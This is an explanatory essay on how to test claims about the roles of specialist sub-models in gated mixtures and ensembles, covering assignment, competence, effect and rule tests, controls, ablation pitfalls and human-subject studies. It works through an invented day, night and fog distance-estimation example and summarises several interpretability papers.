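Ternovtsii and Bilak could test the name "time expert" because it implies that blocking the expert makes time words less likely, which might have turned out to be false. Each sense of "role" implies something different, so each needs its own test.

### Four tests

An engineer should write down the role and choose the groups first, then run the tests on data that was not used to train the models or name their roles. Otherwise the engineer can easily adjust the description until it fits.

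| Claim about N | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment: the system uses N at night | Someone who has only the written role predicts N's weights on new images | The predictions are no better than always guessing N's average weight |
| Competence: N is the best model at night | Measure every model's error on every group | Another model has a lower error at night, by more than chance would explain |
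| Effect: N makes the system more accurate at night | Remove N, or swap its weight with another model's | The error at night does not rise |
| Rule: N judges distance by the gap between the tail lights | People or a second model use the rule to predict how N's output changes when the image changes | The predictions are no better than predictions made without the rule |

To score the assignment test, let w be N's actual weight on an image, ŵ the predicted weight and w̄ N's average weight over all the test images. The score is

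S = 1 − Σ(ŵ − w)² / Σ(w̄ − w)².

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the average scores 0.

Researchers can also use artificial data to check whether the gate gives weight to the right sub-networks. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026) did this for a system with four sub-networks in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?* One sub-network had the role of "synergy", meaning information that appears only when the system combines two inputs. On data that contained only synergy, this sub-network received 16 per cent of the weight, less than an equal share of 25 per cent. The other three each received between 22 and 31 per cent on the data meant for them. The system's training already included a loss for each role, so training a sub-network for a named role did not ensure that the gate would weight it accordingly. Adding a penalty for similar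 internal representations raised the four figures to between 27 and 42 per cent.

For the competence test, all the models should process the same images, so that the engineer can subtract one model's error from another's on each image. If N's average advantage over D is 0.5 metres with a margin of error of 0.8, the claim remains unproven. The engineer can also count how often the model with the highest weight is the best one. Lovett, Lim and Vosoughi (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Data Allocation for Expert Specialization and Routing*, trained seven specialists, each a small add-on to the same language model. The same formula determined how much each specialist learned from each prompt and, later, the mixing weights. On new prompts, the specialist with the highest weight had the lowest loss about 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the weights among prompts, this fell to about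 15 per cent, close to the one in seven expected by chance.

This is strong evidence that assignment matched competence, but competence here means only low loss. The loss covers the prompt as well as the response, and nearly half of the training records contain only a prompt. A specialist may therefore win because it predicts the wording of such prompts well, even if it doesn't answer them well.

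Each intervention in the effect test checks something different. Removing a model and rescaling the other weights, as in the removal formula, shows whether the system performs as well without it. Swapping two models' weights keeps both in use and shows whether it matters which one gets the larger weight. The engineer can also shuffle weights within a group, for example by randomly reassigning each night image's full set of weights to another night image. If the error stays the same, the gate is useful at night only for detecting that it is night. If the error rises, the gate makes useful distinctions among night images that the written role leaves out.

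Retraining a single specialist is another way to test its effect. Lovett and colleagues trained a system on data that included unsafe answers, and 51 per cent of attacks from a standard set of harmful requests succeeded. The gate sent 94 per cent of these requests to one specialist. Retraining that specialist on safe responses lowered the success rate to 2 per cent, with almost no change in how well the system followed ordinary instructions. Training a different specialist on the same responses changed nothing, so the improvement depended on which specialist was retrained.

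A test of a rule should include changes that would not matter if the rule were correct. If N uses only the gap between the tail lights, repainting the car should not change N's estimate. Herbst and colleagues use trigger-and-target sentences in a related test of experts inside a language model.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A system estimates the distance to the car ahead with three specialists, which its engineers call the clear-day model (D), the clear-night model (N) and the fog model (F). To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's error and weight are the same for every image in a group, and the groups are equal in size. A plus sign means the estimate is too high, and the weights are in brackets.

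| Group | Error of D, in metres | Error of N, in metres | Error of F, in metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | +2 (0.8) | −4 (0.2) | +9 (0) |
| Clear night | +12 (0) | +5 (0.8) | +5.5 (0.2) |
| Fog | +6 (0.4) | +8 (0) | −7 (0.6) |

By day, the system's error is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 metres. The next table gives the size of its error in each group before and after removing each model.

| Group | Full system | Without D | Without N | Without F |
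|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Clear night | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Fog | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 6.0 |

Someone who knows only the three names would predict that each model has a weight of 1 in its own group and 0 elsewhere. These predictions score 0.77 for N, 0.38 for D and −0.07 for F. The score for F is negative even though F has the highest weight in fog, because the prediction based on the name "fog model" is too high in fog and too low at night. A fuller description, such as "a little over half the weight in fog and some at night", would score much higher.

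The engineers also propose a rule that D's distance estimate depends only on how tall the car looks, and rises as the car looks shorter. A colleague uses the rule to predict whether the estimate will rise, fall or stay the same in each of 60 edited photographs. The colleague is right about 27 of the 30 edits that resize the car, but only 11 of the 30 that change the road or the sky. D clearly uses the car's height, but it also uses something in the background. Nobody has proposed a rule for N or F.

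| Claim | Assignment | Competence | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D is the clear-day model | Mostly by day, but also in fog | Best by day and in fog | Large by day and in fog | True but incomplete, since the system also needs D in fog |
| N is the clear-night model | Mostly at night | Best at night, by 0.5 metres | Small at night, larger by day | True of where the system uses N, but F could almost replace it there |
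| F is the fog model | Mostly in fog | Worse than D in fog | Large in fog | False if it means the best model in fog; F is useful because it offsets D's error |

Swapping the weights of D and F in fog would lower the error from 1.8 metres to 0.8. F is therefore valuable in fog, but the gate gives it too much weight.

### Controls

Replacing the gate's weights with equal weights shows how much of the system's accuracy depends on the gate. In the invented example, equal weights give errors of 2.3 metres by day, 7.5 at night and 2.3 in fog, so the gate helps in every group. Lovett and colleagues ran this control on their seven specialists. The full mixture beat a single model trained on all the data by 0.109 nats (a unit of prediction loss), and the equally weighted mixture beat it by 0.066. Combining the specialists without a gate therefore gave about three fifths of the improvement.

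A random gate tests whether the weights have to match the inputs, so it should change only that match. When Lovett and colleagues picked one specialist at random for each prompt, the result was 0.414 nats worse than the single model, but this control also removed the benefit of blending. When they kept the blend but assigned the weights to the wrong specialists, the result was only 0.067 nats worse. The second control is a fairer test of whether the gate matches specialists to prompts. Zhou and colleagues used a similar control in their study of neurons. Two samples of text from one domain might share important neurons merely because both use the same experts, so the researchers calculated the overlap expected if each expert contributed the same number of neurons as before, chosen at random. The real overlap was higher in every layer and domain.

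Retraining from new random starting points shows whether a role belongs to the design or to one run. Before comparing two runs, the engineer has to pair up their models. Suppose model A from the first run has a similarity of 0.9 to model X from the second and 0.8 to model Y, while model B has a similarity of 0.8 to X and 0.1 to Y. Pairing the two most similar models first matches A with X and B with Y, for a total of 1.0. Optimal assignment picks the pairing with the highest total, which is A with Y and B with X, at 1.6. *PRISM* does this with a standard algorithm called Hungarian matching. Because the algorithm maximizes total similarity, it will find some resemblance even between unrelated runs. The engineer should therefore also match models whose group labels have been shuffled, and count only resemblance beyond that level.

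The most important control for claims about ensembles is a conventional ensemble with the same number and size of models. Suppose the engineers in the example train three models on all the images and average their predictions. At night these models miss by 5.1, 5.5 and 5.9 metres. Somebody could call the best one "the night model", although its lead of 0.4 metres arose by chance in training. N's lead over F at night is 0.5 metres, so it may also be due to chance. D's lead by day is 2 metres, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

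The assignment test is pointless for an average, since every member's weight is always one third. The competence, effect and rule tests still work, as do tests with people. Lovett and colleagues include an ensemble in their accuracy comparisons, but a mixture could be more accurate without having clearer roles. Unless researchers run the role tests on both systems, the claim that models' roles are easier to explain in a gated mixture than in an ensemble remains untested.

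### How a control can reverse the result

Tian, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity*, show how much a result can depend on what the control holds fixed. They studied three language models in which a router picks several experts for each token, and asked what a lower-scoring expert adds to the higher-scoring ones. For each expert, they found the 128 directions that best describe the tokens it receives. They then took the part of a token's representation that the higher-scoring experts' directions leave uncovered, and measured what share of it the lower-scoring expert's directions cover.

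The first test compared each chosen expert with a control expert from a different set of experts, matched for how often the router uses them. The chosen expert added less than the control in all 39 comparisons, which covered different models, layers and ranks. The second test kept the real higher-scoring experts in place and replaced only the expert under test, and the chosen expert then added more than the control in all 39.

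Invented numbers show how both results can be true. Suppose the real higher-scoring experts leave 20 per cent of a token uncovered, and the chosen expert covers a tenth of that. The other experts in the control set suit the token less well and leave 50 per cent uncovered, and the control expert covers an eighth of that. The control expert appears better, but only because more of the token was left uncovered. With the real higher-scoring experts, it might cover only a twelfth of the remainder, less than the chosen expert's tenth. An engineer who used only the first control would wrongly conclude that the router picks its lower-scoring experts badly.

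The fog model, F, in the earlier example is a similar case. Giving F's weight to N while keeping D in place would raise the error in fog from 1.8 metres to 7.2. Testing each model alone would not reveal this, because F is less accurate than D on its own.

Covering more of a representation does not guarantee better predictions, so Tian and colleagues also tested the effect on next-token prediction. Adding the next expert improved it in 24 of 39 cases, and the other 15 were inconclusive. They advise engineers to test each deletion of an expert with the remaining experts in place, because every removal changes what the others contribute.

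### What removal can get wrong

Removing a complete specialist from a weighted sum is a fairly gentle intervention, since the other specialists never receive its output. By contrast, removing a component inside a language model can give later layers a combination of values that no text would produce. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) calls this a fundamental problem with ablation. The damage may come from these unusual values, which would make it weak evidence of what the component normally does.

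The damage also depends on what replaces the component's output. Common choices are zero, its average, or its value on some other text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes using whichever constant harms the model least, on the grounds that any further harm comes from feeding the model misleading values. By this standard, the usual methods typically greatly overstate a component's importance.

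Compensation causes the opposite error. When researchers remove a component, others often seem to take over its work, so the component looks less important than it was. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the others often do nothing new. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the answer. The researchers weakened the signal from these core neurons step by step and measured what other components contributed. For most of them, the contribution followed a straight line,

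E(λ) = a + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the core neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they signal the opposite answer. Suppose a is 1 and γ is −3. The component contributes −2 in the normal model, so it works against the answer, and +1 once the signal is gone. It appears to have stepped in, but it has followed the same rule throughout. Of the 81 components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The researchers had selected components connected with words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere.

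Their advice to treat removal as one dose among many also applies to mixtures of complete models. In the invented example, if F has weight w in fog and D has the rest, the system's error is |6 − 13w| metres. Lowering F's weight from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces the error from 1.8 to 0.8 metres, but lowering it to 0.2 raises the error to 3.4, and removing F raises it to 6. An engineer who tried only full removal would miss that F's weight of 0.6 is too high.

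Separately trained specialists can't compensate when one of them is removed, but a gate that receives their features or predictions might. With such a gate, the engineer should measure the effect of the removal twice, once with the original blending weights held fixed and once after rerunning the gate. The first measurement isolates the specialist's contribution to the blend, and the second shows how the whole system would perform without it.

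### Groups that hide a role

A tester who groups the inputs the wrong way can miss a real division of work. In *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, a system learned to reconstruct drawings without class labels. With 5 components, one handled mainly faces and cats, and another handled cats and similar curved shapes. With 23, different components handled pencils at different angles and cats drawn in different ways. A table of the 23-component results with one row for cats and one for pencils would show each class spread over several components, and a tester might conclude that the components had no roles.

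The fog row in the invented example could hide something similar. Suppose F's error of 7 metres is an average of 1 metre in fog at night and 13 metres in fog by day, while D misses by 6 metres in both. F would be the best model for fog at night, and the name "fog model" would be too broad rather than wrong.

This problem is worse in language models. Lasy and colleagues note that the narrow categories in text far outnumber the experts in a layer, so several categories must share an expert. If the tester's list includes only one of them, the expert may look like a pure specialist. Shuffling weights within a group can show that the group is too coarse, but not how to divide it. To find a division, the engineer can collect the inputs on which each model does best and look for what they have in common. Any new group needs testing on fresh data, because a search through enough small groups will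 always find one where some model does best by chance.

### Tests with people

A role can pass every test so far without helping anyone understand the system. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a substitute for understanding, such as the number of features a model uses. In human-grounded evaluation, people perform a simplified task. Application-grounded evaluation uses the real task and the people who normally do it, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.

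Tests of assignment, competence and effect are functionally grounded unless people make the predictions. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded tests most suitable for kinds of model that experiments with people have already shown to be interpretable. Such experiments are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers with relevant keywords, of which 128 (0.7 per cent) reported a study with people. The share is probably higher among papers that propose an explanation method, since the keywords would also pick up papers that only mention the subject.

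Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two human-grounded tasks that suit a role by rule. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output from an input and an explanation. In counterfactual simulation, the person says what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Ismail and colleagues used a form of forward simulation in their study with fifteen people.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested forward simulation with 200 people. A simulated AI sorted curves into two classes by whether one stretch contained a peak or a valley, and a heat map highlighted that stretch with varying accuracy. When the highlighting was fully correct, participants correctly predicted 69 per cent of the AI's decisions, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the highlighting overlapped the right stretch by only 70 per cent, they correctly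 predicted 54 per cent.

Even with correct highlighting, 28 of 51 participants got fewer than 16 of the 20 test questions right. Of the 23 who did better, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used. The other 11 may have learned it without being able to put it into words, so a study should ask people both to predict and to explain. Asking people only whether they feel they understand is a poor substitute. With 55 per cent overlap, participants did little better than chance, but 37 per cent agreed they understood how the AI worked.

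The best form of explanation also depends on the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people if-then rules, the coefficients of a linear model, or both. Coefficients helped most with predictions about wine quality, where the relationships were closer to linear, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear. Participants did worse on counterfactual tasks than on forward simulation. A rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change faces a counterfactual task, so good results in forward simulation would not show that a specialist's rule helps the applicant.

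None of these experiments compares a gated mixture with a conventional ensemble. A suitable experiment would give one group the specialists' written roles and weights, give another the ensemble members' contributions and measured strengths, and ask both to predict what happens when an input changes or a model is missing. Both systems should use the same kind of model and be about equally accurate. Baer and colleagues calculated that 50 people per group, answering 20 questions each, would give their experiment an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 8.6 percentage points.
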